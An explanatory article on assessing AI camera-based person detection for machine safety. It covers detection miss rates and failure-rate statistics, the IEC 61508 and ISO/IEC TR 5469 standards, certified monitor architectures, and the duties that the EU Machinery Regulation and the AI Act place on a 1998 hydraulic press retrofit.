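Someone could still leave a fault off the list, but a completed list applies to every light curtain of the same design, and a technician can deliberately cause most of these faults on a workbench. *AI at work* (2021) notes that, for safety-critical functions, a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI only referred to classic devices such as light barriers.

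The owner has reasons to want an AI camera instead of a laser barrier or a fence. A laser barrier needs a large clear area around the machine and can stop it for a passing trolley or a drop of water, according to an article on AI cameras in the Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník. In many plants with fences, according to the same article, technicians unscrew one half of the gate's electromagnetic lock and fix it to the other half so that the machine runs with the gate open. A camera that recognises people could ignore the trolley, and technicians would have less reason to bypass it.

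### What the assessor asks about the camera

The closest published counterpart to the press camera comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near but lets it continue when a driverless vehicle passes. Three ceiling cameras watch the arm from different angles, so that one can see a person hidden from another.

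The assessor starts with the specification. A light curtain's specification fits in one sentence, such as "detect any object thicker than 14 millimetres that crosses this plane". For the camera, somebody has to define a person. A bare hand counts, and so does a hand in a grey glove, but it is less clear what the network should do with a sleeve behind a metal sheet. Nobody can write the rule in terms of pixels, which is the reason for using a neural network at all. Kurzidem and colleagues treat the training data as the nearest thing to a specification, and also list the conditions in which the system has to work, such as lighting, dust, the objects people carry and how fast people move. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the design of a machine-learning model fixes how it learns but not what it learns, so careful design alone can't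 rule out dangerous behaviour.

An AI camera also needs a large set of images. Ten kinds of clothing, eight postures, six positions around the press, five light levels and four carried objects make 9,600 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to 960,000. By contrast, a technician tests a light curtain by moving a rod of the rated thickness through the beams at a few heights. The camera's network may also learn to recognise daylight instead of people if every picture of an occupied zone comes from the day shift and every picture of an empty one from the night shift.

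Robustness concerns small changes that shouldn't matter, such as oil mist on the lens or a flickering lamp. As an example of a testable requirement, Kurzidem and colleagues specify that a tiny, precisely defined amount of noise in a clear image may cause no more than 0.01% new errors. The sensor standard IEC 62998-1 addresses similar issues for any sensor technology. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers the dependability of detection and environmental influences, and relates both to the existing PL and SIL grades. A revised draft appeared in 2026.

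The assessor's central question is how often the network misses someone. The Fraunhofer detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people marked in 2,520 test frames, or about 25%. The team had filled the test set with hard cases, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. The misses fell into three groups, all of which occur in factories: people hidden behind something they carried, people in unusual postures such as tying a shoe, and people in unusual clothing such as a fire-protection suit.

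Hardware faults are the most familiar part of the assessment. Engineers can estimate how often the chips and cables fail, as they do for valves and door switches. A camera that freezes on an image of an empty zone is more dangerous than one that goes dark, because the frozen image looks normal. To catch this, engineers can number the images and have the press shut down when the number stops rising.

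The last item is how long the system takes to respond. Suppose the ram needs 150 milliseconds to stop after the signal and a light curtain needs 15 milliseconds to send it. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a limb speed of 2,000 millimetres a second, so the curtain has to stand at least

2,000 mm/s × 0.165 s = 330 mm

from the die. (The full calculation adds an allowance for how far a hand gets before the device detects it.) A camera that takes 30 images a second, with a network that needs 50 milliseconds, could respond to a single image in about 83 milliseconds, and the distance would be 467 millimetres. But one look is unreliable. If the engineers count on nine images in a row, as the Fraunhofer team considered doing, those alone take 300 milliseconds. The total is then half a second and the distance a full metre. An operator's arm doesn't reach that far, so the operator would have to step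 forward with every sheet and step back before every stroke.

Checking images more often also produces more false alarms. At 30 images a second, the network checks about 2.6 million images a day on a press that runs round the clock. If it wrongly detects a person in one image out of 100,000 and each such error stops the ram, the press stops unnecessarily about 26 times a day.

### The rule of three

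The owner might propose running the camera for a long time and counting the misses instead of answering these questions. Simple statistics show how long that would take.

Suppose the camera fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through n hours without a failure is then

e^(−λn).

If λ were so high that this probability fell below 5%, a test without failures would have been an unlikely stroke of luck. The tester can therefore rule out such rates with 95% confidence. The boundary lies where e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives

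λ = ln 20 ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, n hours without a failure show that the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n per hour. PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years on one machine. A hundred machines could collect the hours in 3.4 years, but a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The press needs PL e, which is ten times stricter, so its test would take 3,420 machine-years without a failure.

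Hours when nobody comes near the press don't count here. If the operator reaches in once a minute, 3 million hours contain 180 million entries, and the camera would have to detect all of them. If the network had found all 7,532 people marked in the Fraunhofer test set, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on its miss rate at one in 2,500. At 60 entries an hour, that would still allow a miss every 42 hours.

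Kurzidem and colleagues try a shortcut. They aim for PL b, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If the network misses a person in 25.18% of images and each image is a fresh chance, the probability of missing the person nine times in a row is

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶,

which is below 10⁻⁵. This compares a probability per sequence of images with a limit per hour. With 60 entries an hour, the result would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, far above the limit. But three more images would repair that, so the mismatch of units is the smaller problem.

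The larger problem is that the calculation treats each image as a new chance to detect the worker. The team states that it holds only if the samples are independent. A worker who bends down to tie a shoe looks much the same in the ninth image as in the first, a third of a second earlier. If 1% of entries involve a posture or garment that the network can't recognise, it will miss about 1% of entries however many images it examines. At 60 entries an hour, that is about one miss every hour and forty minutes.

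The same objection applies to the 342 years. The figure shows how far ordinary testing falls short, but assessors don't ask for a test that long. The standards set failure rates only for random hardware faults, and a missed detection is a systematic fault. Even 3 million hours without a failure wouldn't protect the owner if the plant then bought gloves in a new colour, because the test would have been run under different conditions.

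### What the standards provide

IEC 61508 mentions AI in a single row of two tables. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that the row marks AI as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. The reasons include the difficulty of making AI predictable, understandable and testable. A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended" by justifying it and getting the assessor's agreement. The row is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and concerns AI that responds to faults while a system is running, so it is unlikely to have been written with cameras in mind.

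KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, published *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, in which specialists at the German accident insurers' research institute conclude that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI. They add that the committee revising the standard had made no provision to include any. That was before 2024, and the revision has been slow. When the certification company exida approved a new sensor in June 2026, it still used the 2010 edition for the assessment.

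A separate document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, provides guidance instead. It sorts uses of AI into levels by their influence on the safety function. The table's examples apply these levels to the press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the press |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and makes its decisions | The network decides whether the ram stops |
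| A2 | Part of the safety system, but doesn't make its decisions | A network checks whether the lens is dirty |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety function | A language model drafts the guard program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI sets the pace, so the operator reaches in more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and well separated from it | A camera counts finished parts |

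A second scale classifies the technology by how far engineers can use existing functional safety standards to develop and review it. They can do so entirely for Class I AI, partly for Class II and not at all for Class III. A small formula fitted to well-understood physics might be in Class I. A neural network that recognises people can't be. It belongs in Class II if the developer can find other methods to cover what the standards don't, and in Class III otherwise.

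KAN objects that this second scale ignores the features of the technology and sorts AI by whether it complies with functional safety standards, even though the report was written because those standards don't address AI. KAN adds that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the machine is. A camera on a press and a camera on a low-risk conveyor would both be A1.

An assessor also can't certify compliance with TR 5469. According to Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*, a summary from a testing group, TR 5469 is a technical report, which offers guidance rather than requirements, and it doesn't translate AI performance into a SIL, the number the press's owner would need.

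The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. The first part will contain requirements, the second guidance and the third worked examples. The committee registered the first part in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing, *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* (ISS). In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described the specification as a committee draft and stated that no standard yet existed for building AI into safety-critical systems.

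### A certified monitor around an uncertified AI

Most engineers avoid the problem by keeping the AI out of the safety function. They let the AI run the machine and add a simple certified device that limits what the AI can do. TR 5469 describes this pattern as a supervision function with constraints. Its other two patterns are a conventional backup that takes over when the AI fails, and several AI models that vote.

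Suppose a robot arm loads the press, and an AI chooses its path and speed. A certified scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and a safety controller stops the arm when that distance falls below a limit. The controller compares two numbers, so an assessor can check it completely. The limit doesn't depend on the AI, so it applies to any movement the AI proposes.

The limit has to allow for the worst case. If the scanner and controller need 0.1 seconds to react and the arm brakes at 5,000 mm/s², an arm moving at 2,000 mm/s needs another 0.4 seconds to brake, so it stops after half a second. In that time, the arm covers 600 millimetres and a person walking towards it at 1,600 mm/s, the walking speed that Kurzidem and colleagues use, covers 800, which makes 1,400 in total. The table repeats this calculation for lower speeds and gives the floor area for an arm with a reach of 1.5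 metres and the time for a movement of two metres.

| Arm speed | Distance to keep clear | Floor area | Time for a 2 m movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 mm/s | 1,400 mm | 26 m² | 1.4 s |
| 1,000 mm/s | 680 mm | 15 m² | 2.2 s |
| 500 mm/s | 395 mm | 11 m² | 4.1 s |
| 250 mm/s | 271 mm | 10 m² | 8.1 s |

If an aisle runs 700 millimetres beyond the arm's reach, the arm has to stay at or below about 1,000 mm/s to avoid stopping whenever someone walks past. At that speed, each movement takes 57% longer than it could. The actual rules add further allowances, so the required distances are larger. The same limit applies when the object in the aisle is a pallet, because the scanner can't tell a pallet from a person. An AI that could tell them apart would recover some of the speed, but a person's safety would then depend on the AI again.

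This arrangement works better for an AI that chooses actions than for one that perceives. A monitor can easily check whether a speed is too high, but it can't check that "nobody is in the zone" without looking for people itself, because a wrong "nobody" is the same output as a correct one. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a verifiable monitor that detects when an AI component has failed and brings the system to a safe state. That works when there is a detectable sign of failure, such as an image unlike anything in the training data. There may be no such sign when the network overlooks a crouching worker in an ordinary scene.

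Kurzidem and colleagues therefore add a conventional motion detector, which responds to anything that moves, even if the network doesn't recognise it. It would notice the worker tying a shoe, but could lose track of one lying unconscious beside the arm. It also responds to the driverless vehicles that the system is supposed to ignore. If the network is allowed to overrule the detector by classifying a moving object as a vehicle, safety depends on the network. Otherwise, the arm stops for every vehicle.

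A second network is another possible check. If each of two networks misses 1% of entries and their misses are independent, both miss the same entry only 0.01% of the time. But if half of each network's misses come from postures that neither has learned, both fail on at least 0.5% of entries, fifty times as many. Engineers can reduce such common causes of failure on the press's door by using switches of opposite types, but two networks often learn from the same public image collections.

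The remaining option is to let the AI add stops but never prevent one. The press could keep its light curtain and add a camera that also watches the space behind the machine. If the camera misses someone, the operator is no worse off than before, as long as nobody has started to rely on it. Flehmig and colleagues use AI in a similar way when ships refuel with hydrogen. Their system predicts how a leak will spread so that operators can act early, while a conventional emergency shutdown triggers automatically once the gas becomes flammable. They place the AI at usage level D. An AI used this way doesn't count toward the required protection, so the owner can't use the camera to justify moving the curtain closer or leaving it out.

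### Sensors that already have a certificate

At least one AI camera has been certified. In April 2025 the Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its NeuraSafe camera met SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the standard, and called it the first camera sensor of its kind with such a certificate. Technický týdeník names TÜV, the German family of testing organisations, as the certifier. The camera recognises people and body parts, slows a robot when someone enters an outer zone and stops it when they enter an inner one. Invanta reports that customers use its sensors around presses, crushers and robot lines, and that it is working towards higher SIL ratings.

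The old table in IEC 61508 advises against AI above SIL 1. SIL 1 corresponds to PL b or c, so the camera can't replace the guard door on the hand-loaded press. It might watch the back of a slow press that people rarely approach and could step away from, where the standard's risk assessment calls for PL c. The announcement doesn't give the camera's dangerous failure rate or the clothing, lighting and distances its certificate covers, so the owner would have to read the certificate. The failure rate matters because SIL 1 also covers devices that reach only PL b.

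Cameras without a trained network have held higher safety grades for some time. According to Industrie Online's dealer listing, *SafetyEYE security camera system*, SafetyEYE reaches PL d and SIL 2. It detects objects that enter user-defined spaces and needs at least 300 lux of light. The sensor maker Sick has a PL c camera that monitors a three-dimensional protective field by timing how long light takes to return. These devices can reach their grades without distinguishing people from other objects because they respond to anything large enough in the monitored space.

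exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (June 2026) covers ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, at PL d. The sensor's safety function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a minimum size. exida lists 2,951 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours, or one in about 39 years. The sensor's self-tests catch 95% of them. The remaining 150 per billion hours give a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one undetected dangerous failure in about 760 years. Like the figures for the press's valves and switches, this one comes from a calculation, not a long test. exida addressed design errors separately, by confirming that Sonair's development process met the requirements for SIL 2.

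New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reports that Sonair sells the sensor as an independent layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI. This is another example of the monitor arrangement. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the Munich institute developed for Hitachi so that industrial robots can use AI-based control.

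### What a model update does to the evidence

The ADAR certificate applies to hardware version 1.3.5 and software version 2.0.0, and a surveillance audit by exida is due in January 2027. When engineers change a line of conventional safety software, they trace which functions use that line, repeat the tests for those functions and argue that the rest is unaffected.

Retraining a neural network changes most of its millions of internal numbers, so nobody can identify a part that stayed the same. Suppose the old network missed the person in 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one misses 60. The new one is better on average, but its 60 misses may include 20 people the old one detected. If those 20 all wear the welding jackets that one plant uses, the new network makes that plant more dangerous.

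Operating experience doesn't carry over to an updated model either. A fleet of 100 cameras running round the clock collects 219,000 hours in three months. By the rule of three, that many hours without a miss put an upper bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour on the failure rate, which is too high even for PL b. A maker that updated its model every quarter would need about 1,370 cameras to show a failure rate below one in a million an hour before the next update restarted the count.

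To reduce the work, the maker can keep every image that any earlier version missed and require each new version to pass them all. It can also run the new network silently beside the old one for some weeks and examine every case where they disagree. Both methods help to find errors, but neither justifies skipping the rest of the assessment. A network that keeps learning at the press would be harder still to certify because, according to ISO/IEC, its behaviour "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested" version. Nemko Digital notes that TR 5469 offers little guidance on such systems.

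The practical way to certify such a camera is to freeze its model. An owner who buys one in 2027 may therefore still be running the same network in 2035, when far better ones exist. By contrast, a company that makes an AI coding assistant can replace its model every few weeks, and a user who dislikes the new model can return to the old one the same day.

### Too slow, or slow for good reason

Amir Sharif, founder of the robot-safety company 3Laws, argues in *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026) that standards written for fixed arms behind fences assume movements that someone programmed in advance, while robots now learn new tasks and share space with people. Sharif would replace the fence with a boundary that software redraws as people and robots move, and replace costly certified parts with cheaper sensors of different kinds that engineers validate as a whole. Sharif's company would gain from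 these changes, but the slow pace of standards work supports the complaint. The committee registered TS 22440 in May 2024 and was still working on a draft two and a half years later, while image-recognition models improved several times over.

Delay can also make workers less safe. An imperfect camera could be better than a fence whose lock somebody has bypassed, which gives no protection. Neither Sharif nor Invanta reports injury figures, however, so the size of this effect is unknown.

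Defenders of this caution can point to the Fraunhofer results. A plant that bought such a detector for its good average performance would have learned about the shoe-tying problem from an accident. Inadequate specification was the most frequent primary cause of the control-system incidents that Britain's HSE analysed, and a trained network lacks a complete specification. Railways are cautious too. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they don't currently use AI to detect obstacles on the track, because lives are at stake and current standards don't fully cover it.

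The two sides are closer than they sound, since Sharif also wants a predictable safety core that keeps working when the AI is wrong. They differ on whether several cheap sensors can replace one certified device, which depends on whether the sensors fail at different times. There is some reason to expect this of an ultrasonic sensor and a camera, because oil on a lens doesn't affect sound, but much less reason to expect it of two cameras with similar networks. Where a failure could crush a hand under a ram, most engineers think waiting for certification is right. The case for waiting is weaker around a slow robot arm, where the alternative is often a fence that workers bypass.

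## European law on AI in machinery

The law determines who must show that an AI camera fitted to a press protects people, and who checks the result. In Europe, the main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers. Before selling a machine, or first using one it built for itself, a manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets legal safety requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine.

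Who carries out the assessment depends on the regulation's Annex I, which lists riskier products in two parts.

| Product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | Most machines | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B | Hand-loaded metal presses, devices that detect people, logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
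| Annex I, Part A | Safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" | Always a notified body |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the European Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a machine follows one, the authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. A notified body is an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products before sale. It can examine a sample of a series-produced product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or inspect a single machine. Certificates for a product type last at most five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

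The hydraulic press is in Part B because an operator loads it by hand and its ram travels further than 6 millimetres and faster than 30 millimetres a second. A light curtain is in Part B too. Unlike makers of Part A products, makers of Part B products can avoid a notified body by following the right standards.

### Software as a safety component

Under the regulation, a safety component can be physical or digital, including software. It must be intended to perform a safety function, be sold separately, and endanger people if it fails. The machine must also be able to run without it, or with an ordinary part in its place. A light curtain on a press fits this definition because the press can still stamp metal without it. An AI camera sold to stop the ram when it detects a hand also fits, but a camera that counts finished parts does not.

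If a press builder trains its own network and sells only complete presses, the network isn't a safety component, because nobody sells it separately. Part A therefore has a second category, for machines with such a system built in. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises that the notified body assesses only the built-in system. The rest of the press follows the rules for Part B.

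### Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers neural networks that learn before sale and then stay fixed. This matters because most neural networks in machines work this way.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that Part A covers frozen networks too, because learned behaviour is hard to predict even if the network stops learning before sale. Intertek would earn money from the additional assessments, but the regulation's criteria for Part A give its argument some support. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertain risk assessment methods, and both apply to a frozen network that detects people. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024) also equates high-risk AI in machinery with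 self-evolving safety functions, without an exception for frozen networks. But the draft carries a disclaimer that it isn't the Commission's official position.

The ordinary meaning of the words suggests the opposite, since a frozen network doesn't evolve. Elsewhere, the regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle. That requirement would have little effect if the network never changed after sale.

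The Commission is preparing a guide that should address the question. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, tracks the guide's progress in a running report, *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The first four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, came out as drafts in October 2026, and the Commission's expert group approved them on 5 November. The group drafting the guide had not yet fully approved the chapter on AI safety functions. The complete guide is due by the end of 2026, a few weeks before the regulation applies. It won't be binding, so a court could still read the phrase differently.

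Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving currently makes little practical difference for the press camera. Even if it doesn't, the camera is still a device that detects people and belongs in Part B. Its maker could then avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, and no such standard exists for a neural network that recognises people. Once one does, the maker could assess a camera with a frozen network without a notified body under the narrow reading, but not under Intertek's.

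The answer already matters for some other products. Suppose a company sells software that monitors the sound of a hydraulic pump and releases the pressure when a hose is about to burst. The regulation's list of safety components includes software for safety functions, but Part B has no separate category for it. Under the narrow reading, the company could probably assess the product itself.

### Requirements for learning systems

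Annex III of the regulation sets out the safety requirements, including some specifically for control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some degree of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep the machine safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

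For all control systems, the manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A press could therefore keep learning how to save oil, as long as nothing it learned affected safety, but a camera that kept learning what a hand looks like would be much harder to justify.

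Software-based safety systems with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must provide for each record to be kept for a year. A camera that checks 30 images a second makes about 946 million decisions a year. If each record contains only the time, the result and a confidence score, perhaps 100 bytes, a year's records take up about 95 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. If the system must also keep the images, at 100 kilobytes each, it needs about 95 terabytes. The regulation does not specify whether the images must be kept. An authority investigating why a camera failed to detect a hand would learn far more from the images, but keeping them means the plant holds a year of pictures of its operators.

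Some of the new requirements concern cybersecurity and also apply to machines without AI. Connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine has to identify the software it needs to operate safely, collect evidence of any intervention in that software, and keep a log of uploaded safety software versions for five years. If a builder included a gateway like the one on the old press in a new machine, it would be assessed against these requirements too.

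### Three changes to a 1998 press

The owner of a press built in 1998 doesn't have to bring it up to the new requirements when the regulation starts to apply, unless somebody makes a substantial modification to it. Under the regulation, a modification is substantial only if all of the following are true.

1. Somebody changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after its first sale or use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
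3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. Dealing with that hazard or risk requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

In the examples below, a light curtain protects the operator of the 1998 press, and the press's builder planned none of the changes. Each change therefore meets the first two conditions.

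| Change | Higher risk or new hazard? | Remedy of the kind in condition 4? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only vibration monitor | No | No | No |
| AI varies the speed within the builder's limits | Normally no | No | Normally no |
| AI runs the ram faster than the builder allowed | Yes | Depends on the remedy | Possibly |
| AI camera replaces the light curtain | Very probably | Yes | Very probably |

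The vibration monitor is a sensor with its own battery and radio, held to the frame by a magnet. It sends readings to a model that predicts wear, but it can't send anything to the press. It creates no hazard unless the fitter is careless, for example by drilling through a load-bearing part of the frame. If the owner later lets the monitor stop the press to protect people, the owner has to assess that change separately.

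The speed-changing AI is harder to classify. Suppose the builder allowed speeds up to 200 millimetres a second, which means the light curtain has to stand at least 330 millimetres from the die, as in the earlier example. If the AI only chooses speeds between 120 and 200, and the ordinary controls enforce that limit whatever the AI's output, the curtain is still far enough away.

Now suppose the AI raises the speed to 300 millimetres a second. With the same braking force, the ram takes 225 milliseconds to stop instead of 150. With the curtain's own 15 milliseconds, the distance becomes

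2,000 mm/s × 0.240 s = 480 mm.

The curtain is now 150 millimetres too close, so the change has increased an existing risk. Whether it is substantial depends on the remedy. If moving the curtain back solves the problem, the change isn't substantial under the wording of the definition, because the owner hasn't added a protective device. But that may leave enough room for someone to stand between the curtain and the die. In that case, the owner needs another sensor to detect anyone there, and connecting it to the safety controller makes the change substantial. Higher speeds may also strain the frame so much that it needs reinforcing, which is the other remedy in condition 4.

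It seems odd that the legal result depends on the remedy rather than the size of the risk, and the Commission's guide may clarify this. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings, and the chapters published since then don't cover it.

Replacing the light curtain with an AI camera meets the conditions most clearly. Removing the curtain puts the operator at greater risk, and the owner addresses that risk by connecting a new protective device to the safety controller. The owner could argue that the swap adds no risk overall because the camera protects as well as the curtain did. That would be reasonable for a new curtain of the same grade, but for the camera, the owner would need evidence that it misses hands as rarely as the curtain, which is very difficult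 to obtain.

Adding a camera that can only cause extra stops, while keeping the light curtain, is unlikely to be a substantial modification, because it doesn't increase the risk to the operator. The rules are stricter for a manufacturer that includes such a camera in a new press. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, a guard must meet all the requirements for guards even if the manufacturer didn't have to fit it. One reason is that a user who sees an interlock may rely on it instead of switching off the power.

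### The duties of the new manufacturer

Whoever carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer under the regulation. An owner whose own electricians install the camera therefore becomes the manufacturer, but if the owner hires an integrator to do it, the integrator does. It's sensible to settle this in the contract before work starts. A private individual who modifies a machine for personal use is exempt.

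The new manufacturer must assess the risks, ensure that the press meets the applicable requirements, compile technical documentation, complete the conformity assessment and sign the declaration under its sole responsibility. It must also keep the documentation for at least ten years. If it later learns that the press doesn't comply, it must correct the problem. If the press presents a risk, it must also inform the authorities immediately.

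For a stand-alone press, these duties apply to the whole press, not only the new camera. If the press is part of a line with a feeder and a conveyor, and the risk assessment shows that the change affects only the press, the duties do not cover the rest of the line. The missing paperwork from 1998 now becomes a legal problem as well as a practical one. The authorities may ask for the source code or programming logic in the documentation if they need it to check safety, and the owner may have only an executable program without names or comments. In that case, rebuilding the control system or buying a new press may cost less than documenting the old one.

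The company that supplies the AI is responsible for having it assessed. If a sensor maker sells the camera as a safety component, the maker must get it approved by a notified body, and the owner can use the maker's documentation. If the integrator trained the network for this one press, the integrator must go to a notified body, and the simplest option is an inspection of the single machine.

Even when a change isn't substantial, separate EU rules require the owner, as an employer, to give workers safe equipment. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from the Dutch technology industry association, stresses risk assessment and thorough documentation when companies alter machines. A short written record of why the vibration monitor creates no new hazard would be enough for that change, and would help if an inspector asked about it later.

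### What the 2026 amendment changed

Besides the Machinery Regulation, builders of machines with AI faced the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Annex I lists the laws covering those products in two sections. The AI Act applies alongside the product laws in Section A, but most of it doesn't apply directly to products under Section B, where lawmakers instead add its requirements to the product law.

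The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but the requirements for it will be in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them to that regulation's Annex III through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

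The change leaves a gap of about 18 months. From 20 January 2027, a notified body will assess an AI camera against the Machinery Regulation, but the detailed requirements for training data may not apply until August 2028. Until harmonised standards on AI exist for machinery, manufacturers may follow the AI Act's harmonised standards and get the same presumption of conformity. This helps only once the AI Act's standards exist, and the EU gave their delay as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

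The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component to one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The accompanying explanation excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. The speed-changing AI on the press optimises performance, but its failure could endanger the operator if nothing else limited the speed. If a separate safety controller caps the speed, the owner has a much stronger case that the AI isn't a safety component.

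The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) appeared in May, two months before the amendment became law. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers at Taylor Wessing, explain that the guidelines clarify existing obligations and don't create new ones. The guidelines' advice on classification could still be useful for machinery, because the definition of high-risk AI remains in the AI Act. The notified bodies have advised that a machinery assessor doesn't need full designation under the AI Act. They will have to revisit that advice, because it relies on a provision that no longer applies to machinery.

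### Machine builders and trade unions

Machine builders complain mainly that the requirements will apply before the standards for meeting them are ready. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives have asked to postpone the rules on cybersecurity and self-evolving control systems. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record similar requests in April, and a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B". The Commission replied that it didn't foresee a delay and was prioritizing the standards.

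The minutes partly support the builders' complaint. Experts were still checking about 670 existing standards against the new regulation, and the Commission planned to restrict those that didn't cover new requirements such as AI safety. The cybersecurity standard was due in October 2026, three months before manufacturers need it. Without a suitable standard, the maker of a Part B product has to pay for a notified body's assessment even if the product has hardly changed. Manufacturers with certificates under the old directive are in a better position, because those certificates remain valid until they expire and a supplementary certificate only has to cover the new AI or cybersecurity requirements.

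The amendment also addresses the builders' concern about overlap between two laws. A press builder can now expect to find the AI requirements in the law it already follows and to go through one conformity assessment. This makes compliance simpler for a small company with no specialist in AI law.

In 2022 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called for a separate EU directive on algorithmic systems at work, with stronger rights to information and consultation. If machinery moves to Section B, workers could lose a clear rule that applies specifically to AI. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, but this duty isn't among the provisions that the delegated acts must copy into the Machinery Regulation, which mainly concerns manufacturers. Older EU safety law would still require employers to consult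 workers about new technology. Unions can also argue that workers shouldn't have to wait until August 2028 for requirements on how a manufacturer trained the neural network that protects their hands.

Unions also have reason to want obligations in the law rather than in guidance. In April, ETUI, the ETUC's research institute, asked whether the guide could clarify the rules on seat belts in mobile machinery. Member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. Courts will likewise put the legal text ahead of whatever the guide concludes about frozen networks.

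At the same meeting, France objected that a draft international standard was incompatible with the regulation because it would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical. Some participants replied that physical guards shouldn't be the only solution. The dispute matters for AI cameras because their main appeal is that they could replace a fence or a door. Machine builders want to be free to make that replacement where the evidence supports it, but workers could be injured if the evidence is weak.

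### The American approach

In the United States, employers bear most of the legal duty for machine safety at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires them to protect workers from recognised hazards that could cause death or serious injury, and its general rule on machine guarding requires protection at the point where a machine does its work. Builders don't need general approval before selling a machine, and there is no equivalent of the CE mark. Some equipment must be tested, notably electrical equipment, which usually needs approval from a recognised laboratory.

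Under OSHA's rules, an American owner who replaces the light curtain on a 1998 hydraulic press with an AI camera doesn't become the press's manufacturer and doesn't need a notified body. OSHA's guarding rule lists electronic safety devices as one possible method. But the owner has to be able to show that the camera protects the operator, and an inspector may ask for that evidence only after an accident. An owner who has a choice may prefer a light curtain because its reliability is much easier to demonstrate.

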